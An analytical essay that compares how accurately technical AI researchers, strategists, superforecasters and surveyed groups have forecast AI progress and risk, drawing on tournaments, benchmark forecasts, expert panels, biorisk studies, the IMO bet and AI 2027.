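The adversarial collaboration was partly a test of the complaint that people disagreed because they hadn't engaged properly. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well but still didn't converge. Karger argues there is no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours had not. But the concerned participants typically spent much less time than that, and the institute asks whether longer or more intensive contact might work better.

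Critics and supporters disagree about what to conclude from the sceptics not changing their minds. One reader argued that if arguments for AI risk fail to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, the arguments are probably weak. Another replied that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters because they were sceptical, so their continued scepticism was unsurprising. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group thought the result still carried some information, since the sceptics could have found flaws in their early reasoning and raised their forecasts by a few points. The original tournament is better evidence because it didn't select superforecasters for their views on AI, and few of them changed their minds either.

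Both sides thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

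The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

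Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and many thought that killing every human would be very difficult even for an advanced AI. Concerned participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large animals. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. One reader suggested that this difference might come from the positions themselves, since someone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain how it could happen, while a sceptic can point to the lack of precedent.

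The choice of outcome also affects how large the disagreement appears. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, instead of extinction or permanent collapse, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, about eight times the sceptics' estimate for existential catastrophe. Another reader objected that the main definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, because AI systems could take permanent control of the world and leave many people alive. The organisers replied that they had wanted a broader definition, closer to Ord's, but couldn't write clear enough criteria for when humanity had lost its long-term potential. The concerned experts who advised them had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger.

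## Scored group forecasts of AI progress

The 2022 tournament produced only four scored questions about AI performance, but several other groups have forecast AI progress since 2021, and some of their questions now have answers. The results show what kinds of change informed people tend to miss, though they don't compare technical researchers with strategists.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

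In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a crowd forecasting platform, of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for MATH in 2022, but a single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, a score they had thought extremely unlikely. Steinhardt recalled that he and AI experts he had talked to had also expected too little progress.

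In July 2022 he published his own probabilities for the June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU, along with his reasoning. The top qualifying score on MATH was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and the top MMLU score was somewhat above the middle. The forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, were similar, and he judged them slightly better than his own. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range, even though they had an extra month and could have read his forecasts.

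Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind's forecasters. The tournament groups were hard to rank in 2023 because they had forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, so he used Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024 in place of the outcome. Each group had given scores on MATH and MMLU that it thought AI had only a 5% chance of beating by 2024. According to Metaculus, the chance of beating the superforecasters' scores was about 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU, compared with 15% and 30% for the AI experts' scores. Both groups seemed too confident that progress would be slow, especially the superforecasters.

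This method rewards agreement with Metaculus, which was one of the forecasters being compared. The ranking also depends on two benchmarks that tend to rise together, and Steinhardt was ranking his own forecasts along with the others. Still, he was right to put the AI experts ahead of the superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts against the real results in 2025, the experts had done better on both benchmarks.

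Part of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters put the 95th percentile of their MATH forecast for 2024 at 55%, although Minerva reached 50% around the time they were answering. They later raised their forecasts. AI experts may have heard about Minerva sooner, and a strategist who follows AI closely would have heard about it too.

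Steinhardt's written reasoning is better evidence that technical knowledge helps. He listed ways MATH scores could rise, such as larger models and better methods of getting them to reason step by step, and most of these changes contributed, though he forgot that future models would train on more data. But the Metaculus forecast did at least as well as his, and its forecasters' occupations are unknown, so his success doesn't show that a forecaster needs to be a technical researcher.

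One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before it was public. Some readers thought he should have used what he knew to make the forecast more accurate. Others replied that he had a duty to keep it secret. If people with early access to results usually stay out, group forecasts will miss much of what technical researchers at the leading companies know.

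### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, invited its readers and followers to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for predicting rapid progress, to analyse the 421 responses.

The respondents were mostly junior. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. By comparison, 38% of the machine-learning authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

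The table shows the median forecasts and the starting values respondents first saw. OpenAI's o3 model raised several of those starting values while the survey was open.

| What respondents forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
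| Cybench, problems from computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

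The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench. Some respondents commented that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test because the scores might attract scrutiny. The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because it combined two errors that cancelled out. The median of the answers given before o3's release was about 30% too low, and the median of later answers was about 10% too high.

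Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the answer, close to the ideal 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. About a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Five benchmarks that tend to rise together are also too few to establish that a group is well calibrated.

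The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI estimates that the correct starting figure was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, well below the actual result. Even people expecting human-level AI by 2030 didn't foresee that the three companies' combined revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

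Forecasts about danger were also mixed. Respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings it gives its models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons. All three ratings rose. Scored as one forecaster's answers, the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

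### What the AI Digest results show about strategists

Many respondents shared the views of the strategists who expect powerful AI soon and think it could be catastrophic. The typical respondent's forecasts of benchmarks and revenue for 2025 were about right or too low, which is evidence against the criticism that these strategists get carried away and see progress everywhere. The criticism fits better on public concern, which respondents expected to rise about fivefold but which rose by about half. If strategists make the same mistake, they may expect political pressure for regulation sooner than it comes.

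But respondents who shared strategists' views weren't necessarily strategists. 73% of respondents reported experience in AI, so many may have worked as technical researchers, and Epoch AI's analysis doesn't compare scores by profession. Some well-known strategists took part, including Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, but a few high scores don't show how strategists did as a group.

When Epoch AI compared respondents by their timelines, those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored slightly better on their benchmark forecasts than those who expected it by 2030, with averages of 0.059 and −0.014. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. The 2025 results could have clearly favoured one group, because respondents with shorter timelines tended to give higher benchmark forecasts.

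The comparison also includes few sceptics. About four-fifths of the group with longer timelines expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so we can infer little from the results about how people who expect it in 2080 would have done. A person can also expect high benchmark scores and have long timelines. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects the transition to take decades. An important difference between them is how much they think we can learn from benchmarks about progress towards general AI, and no benchmark result alone could settle that disagreement.

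### A panel with both groups in it

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to a direct comparison of technical researchers and strategists, because the Forecasting Research Institute records panellists' professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations. They answer new questions each month, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than most surveys of AI researchers take.

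The computer scientists are mostly technical researchers, and many of the policy experts are strategists. The match is imperfect because "industry" can include managers and investors, and the policy experts come from organisations as different as the Brookings Institution, AI Now and GovAI. Many of the policy experts work on present harms or economic policy and spend little time on existential risk.

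The four professions gave very similar forecasts. The institute compared each pair of professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 would do so by chance even if the professions agreed completely. Because the comparisons aren't independent, the excess over 20 isn't clear evidence of a real difference. Any real differences are probably small compared with the disagreement within each profession.

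The experts disagree widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Knowing whether a panelist is a computer scientist or a policy analyst is little help in predicting their answer.

This is the best evidence so far that technical researchers and strategists expect similar AI progress. It covers what AI will do and how widely people will use it. The first three surveys had no question about the probability of human extinction, the subject on which the tournament's groups disagreed most. The panel also has only 20 experts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, which may be too few to show whether people with early access to results expect faster progress.

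### Where superforecasters expect slower change

Superforecasters and experts on the panel gave statistically indistinguishable answers to 69% of the questions about AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% of the questions and more on 4%. The clearest gap was over self-driving cars' share of American ride-hailing trips, which was 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert expected it to reach 20% by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster says that AI capabilities develop quickly but are deployed slowly, because companies have to deal with new regulations in each city. He still expects self-driving cars to become nearly universal eventually.

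Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about drug discovery. They expected 45% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while experts expected 25%. Their caution on other questions may therefore reflect particular judgements about regulation and adoption rather than a general tendency to predict no change.

By 2026 superforecasters' forecasts had moved closer to the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists twice, about nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap halved because the superforecasters'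 average rose about twice as much. This suggests that events surprised them more, but it can't show whose forecast for 2040 is better.

On two timing questions in the same survey, held in April and May 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. One was when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

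The other asked about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as an affordable commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the median was 80% in both groups. They then gave a year, assuming that this happened, and the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put the middle half of their range between 2039 and 2065.

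The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though news reports could easily present that year as the one by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which on the experts' figures is in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

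### A misreported probability

One of the panel's best-known results was wrong when the institute first published it. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

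Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the question instead asked what percentage of panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 25% for the rapid scenario if they expect a quarter of the panel to choose it. Similarly, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

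One reader also pointed out that a scenario could be the closest of the three without coming true in full. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report and online summary within about two weeks of publication. Both now describe 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. No one can recover the experts' own probabilities from those answers, so the question is weak evidence of how likely they think rapid progress is.

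Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made a similar complaint about a later survey. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company objects to a blog post in which the institute described superforecasters as bullish about AI beating them at forecasting, and argues that the full report gives a more qualified picture. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is still worth checking the exact questions before using the panel's figures.

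### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The panel began in June 2025. Most of its questions concern 2030 or later, but two forecasts already look too low. The institute plans to compare the accuracy of professions and individuals as questions resolve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hardest set of problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, which exceeded the panel's forecast.

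In the spring 2026 survey, panelists also forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had already risen by most of the amount that the median expert and superforecaster expected by the end of the year.

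Underestimates like these can be noticed sooner than overestimates. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. A higher score before then would show that the forecast was too low, but it couldn't be shown to be too high until 2030. Likewise, slow adoption of self-driving cars would count against the experts only at the end of the decade. The first results from any long-range survey will therefore make forecasters look too cautious, even if their forecasts are balanced overall.

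Conditional forecasts take even longer to check, because researchers can score them only if the conditions come about. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the institute, 8 AI forecasting specialists (who are similar to strategists) and 10 superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI reached various levels of ability at AI research.

### Biological risk: tests and laboratories

Forecasts in the institute's studies of AI and biological weapons erred in both directions. In the first study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The biologists study neither AI systems nor AI strategy, so their results mainly test how well specialists foresee AI's effects on their own field, though biosecurity researchers at think tanks are closer to strategists.

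Participants also forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in virus experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, only months after the forecasts. According to the same paper, AI had probably also crossed a second threshold, for long written answers about creating biological threats.

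Part of this mistake was about what existing models could do. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped develop the test, found in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that a model released in February 2024 could already beat the median expert virologist. The AI Digest's respondents, by contrast, were told the current score on each benchmark before forecasting the next score. Specialists who don't know what existing models can do will have trouble forecasting future ones, however well they know their own subject.

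The miss matters because participants thought the threshold was important. The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Taken literally, those figures mean the risk is now five times the experts' first estimate. But people who learn that AI passed a test years early may reasonably conclude that the test was easier than they had assumed, or less closely related to real danger.

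Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use AI models as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the outcome with forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

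| Novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups expected AI to help much more than it did. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one arm of the trial and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Still, if the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, so few successes would have occurred less than 1% of the time.

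Superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least accurate, though the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Virologists may have overestimated novices because they forgot how hard the work is for a beginner. Technical researchers could make a similar mistake by assuming companies and the public will use a new model as skilfully as they do.

Forecasters' accuracy on the trial had little connection with their views on the larger danger. The 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters, but estimates within each group varied by far more than that gap. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

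The two biology studies suggest that AI can do far better than specialists expect on a written test but far worse when helping a beginner in a laboratory. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, while forecasts of practical effects have been too high in some cases and too low in others, as the AI Digest's results for revenue and public concern also show. The risk of catastrophe depends on practical effects, so a technical researcher or strategist who predicts benchmarks well may still judge that risk badly.

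| Source | Groups compared | Scored questions | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasts for 2022 | Hypermind forecasters only | 4 benchmarks | Far too low on MATH |
| Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 | Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind; AI experts and superforecasters through a substitute for the outcome | 2 benchmarks | Steinhardt slightly high on MATH and low on MMLU; Hypermind far too low on MMLU; tournament groups apparently too low |
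| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Respondents with shorter and longer timelines | 10, including 5 benchmarks | Close on most benchmarks; too low on Cybench and revenue; too high on public concern |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Four professions, superforecasters and the public | No scores by group; one forecast overtaken early, another nearly reached | Too low on programming benchmarks |
| Study of AI and epidemic risk | Biology and biosecurity experts, superforecasters | 1 threshold met, a second probably met | Both groups expected the threshold years too late |
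| Parry and colleagues on the laboratory trial | Superforecasters, biosecurity experts, virologists | 2 main outcomes | All too high, superforecasters least |

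## The published predictions of individuals

Individuals have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, while groups have produced scored forecasts of AI progress only in the past few years. The individuals answered different questions at different times, so someone has to find each prediction afterwards, decide what it meant and judge whether it came true. Any of those steps can bias the comparison between technical researchers and strategists.

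### Dates for human-level AI since the 1950s

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, compiled 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which concerned when AI would match people. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the collection. Stuart Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions into a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% year if the predictor named one. Some were easy to convert, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Others were ambiguous. "Within thirty years" could mean a date 30 years away or a range whose midpoint is 15 years away.

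AI Impacts later cut the collection to 65 predictions, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also uses a different rule from Armstrong's. For each statement, it records the latest year by which the author implied that human-level AI was still unlikely, the earliest year by which they implied it was likely, or both. The medians of these years were 2033 and 2037, while Armstrong's rule gave 2030 for the same edited collection, so the choice of rule can change the median by up to seven years. The AI Impacts rule also produces some odd entries, since someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

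Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' dates looked just like non-experts' dates, rested on a misread spreadsheet. In their comparison, about 34% of the 62 predictions classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the 33 classed as non-expert. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, found the error in 2016. She explains in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the public data had no column for whether the author was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

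AI Impacts sorted the authors by their work instead. The median years in the table come from statements made since 2000. The last two columns come from Armstrong's replacement analysis, which covers statements from all periods.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median year for human-level AI | Predicted it 10–25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
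| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The median prediction for general AI was 18 years earlier among researchers working on it than among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least 60 years between the least optimistic. Futurists, the group here closest to strategists, gave almost the same dates as the researchers working on general AI. So the main division was among technical researchers, between those who had chosen to work on general AI and those who hadn't.

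The gap may exist because the researchers working on general AI knew more about it, or because people who expected general AI soon chose to work on it, which would be another selection effect. AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the two groups made their statements at different times, which could also explain part of the gap.

So far, only the oldest predictions have been proved right or wrong. All six made before 1980 gave dates for human-level AI that were less than 30 years away, so all six had failed by 2010. The median date predicted by AI researchers writing before 2000 was 1988, though this is based on only seven predictions. But the people who published dates weren't typical of their field. Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists, which covered about ten times as many people as those six predictions, suggests that most of them didn't expect human-level AI by 2014.

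The medians of the predictions made after 2000 are all still in the future, so none can be tested yet. The earliest are 2030 for futurists and 2033 for general AI researchers.

Later collections have the same bias towards people with something exciting to announce. When AI Impacts compared these public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later. The comparison is rough, and about half the surveys showed no clear difference, but it suggests that lists of famous predictions make the people in a field look more excited than they are.

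### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued about how suddenly AI would become powerful. They looked for a disagreement that would be settled within a few years, and chose whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16%.

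In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's description of the test: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. One reader thought this didn't yet meet the terms of the bet, which Christiano had taken from the IMO Grand Challenge. The rules of that proposed contest also required developers to release their system publicly before the Olympiad began. But a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano reportedly confirmed the result. His confirmation is more credible than most people's judgements of their own forecasts because it went against him.

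Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, so strategists, domain experts and superforecasters all gave numerical forecasts for nearly the same event. The classification is imperfect, since Christiano is also a technical researcher. Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025, while Christiano explained on the page of the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he meant an AI built before that year's contest. A result in July 2025 satisfied both conditions. The tournament worded its question differently, but the Forecasting Research Institute also counted the event as having happened.

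The forecasts' dates match less well. Tournament participants answered between June and October 2022, at least seven months after the original argument. By then, AI had less time left to win a gold medal, which should have lowered their estimates, but many could have known about Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark, which should have raised them.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability | Log score (lower is better) |
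|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 1.83 |
| Tournament's domain experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% | 2.45 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 2.53 |
| Tournament's superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% | 3.77 |

All four thought gold was unlikely. Yudkowsky did best, but Christiano and the domain experts were nearly tied with each other, so the table doesn't show that strategists as a group forecast better than anyone else. It also compares two individuals with the medians of two groups.

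Yudkowsky's probability that an AI would win gold was twice Christiano's, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now have reason to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano proposed this way of updating, then warned that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that readers could reasonably update much less. He had spent a few hours on it and had never worked on automated theorem proving. Before the result, he said gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but he thought the bet provided little evidence about their deeper disagreement over how progress happens.

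Other people would probably have beaten all four forecasts. One reader of Christiano's post thought most people in deep learning would give more than 16%, though Christiano guessed most academics in AI would be closer to his figure. Nobody surveyed either group. Another reader's prediction market traded at 58% at one point early on, until a trader who thought the price far too high bet it down to 40%. Even 40% gives a log score of 0.92, half of Yudkowsky's.

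### Kokotajlo's essay and *AI 2027*

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a strategist who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

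In two of these misses, the event came earlier than Kokotajlo expected. The third, the propaganda forecast, overestimated a social effect, as the AI Digest's respondents did when they forecast public concern. The three misses show that the essay was less accurate than its reputation suggests, but that Kokotajlo wasn't simply exaggerating the speed of change.

Alexander wasn't an independent judge, because he was announcing *AI 2027*, a scenario he had written with Kokotajlo and others, and the success of the earlier essay was a reason to take the new one seriously. It's also hard to say how much of the earlier essay was original. One reader wondered whether the best-informed people following AI in 2021 would have considered it a fairly ordinary forecast. If so, its success is evidence that this community understood AI well, but weaker evidence that Kokotajlo had unusual skill.

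*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and describes AI automating coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened, and estimates that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

At that pace, the scenario's events for the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, would come after about 32 months (21 / 0.65), in late 2027. Its events for the end of 2027 would come in mid-2029. The authors expected somewhat later dates, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow down.

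The predictions behind the 65% figure varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Some of the qualitative predictions were also correct. AI agents that could order food or fill in spreadsheets appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users. But the scenario had one American company three to nine months ahead of the others, and the leading companies were actually within about two months of each other.

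Several choices affected the overall grade. Averaging the 15 predictions directly, instead of first averaging within each category, would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The authors decided against combining the predictions directly because seven of them were about computing power, which they considered less informative. They had also published an incorrect graph of the length of coding task that AI can complete. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model actually implied.

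One low grade arose because *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. As the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, the scenario came out before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The authors later lowered their estimate for early 2025, so by the end of the year AI seemed to have only just reached the level they had originally assumed for the start.

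In August 2026 the authors graded themselves again. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts progress at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. The two grades don't by themselves show that progress sped up, because the second dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and their clear miss on SWE-bench Verified. The authors called their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, though they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. The scenario had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, and they acknowledged that this had apparently not happened.

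Even a perfect grading of the scenario would be an inexact measure of its authors' accuracy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that codes better than the best engineers was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. A critic also noted that a document published in April deserves little credit for predicting the following summer. The more ambitious predictions, about 2027, are still open.

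### Hinton, Amodei and Marcus

A famous failed forecast by a technical researcher is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiology. In November 2016 Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them "within five years", though he added that it might take ten. Five years later, software could match specialists at some narrow scan-reading tasks, but hospitals had trouble hiring enough radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

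Hinton knew better than almost anyone how quickly image recognition was improving. He had much less reason to know what else radiologists do, how regulators approve medical software or who is liable when it makes a mistake. His error fits the pattern of the pandemic and laboratory studies, in which specialists had trouble predicting the practical consequences of technical facts.

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, where he is chief executive. In March 2025 he predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata) judged the prediction false as of September 2025. Her readers disagreed about what the prediction meant. A count of all lines of code would be easy to inflate, because a simple script can generate millions of useless lines. Taylor thought code accepted into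 use at large technology companies was a better measure, and expected that AI had written less than 90% of it. One reader inferred from the context, a discussion of jobs, that Amodei meant economically useful code.

The prediction came closer to being true at Amodei's own company a few months later. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Cherny was describing the success of his own product, and few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic does. Amodei still missed his original deadline, but Cherny's statement suggests that he was wrong mostly about how fast other companies would follow. Amodei also had a commercial reason to expect rapid adoption.

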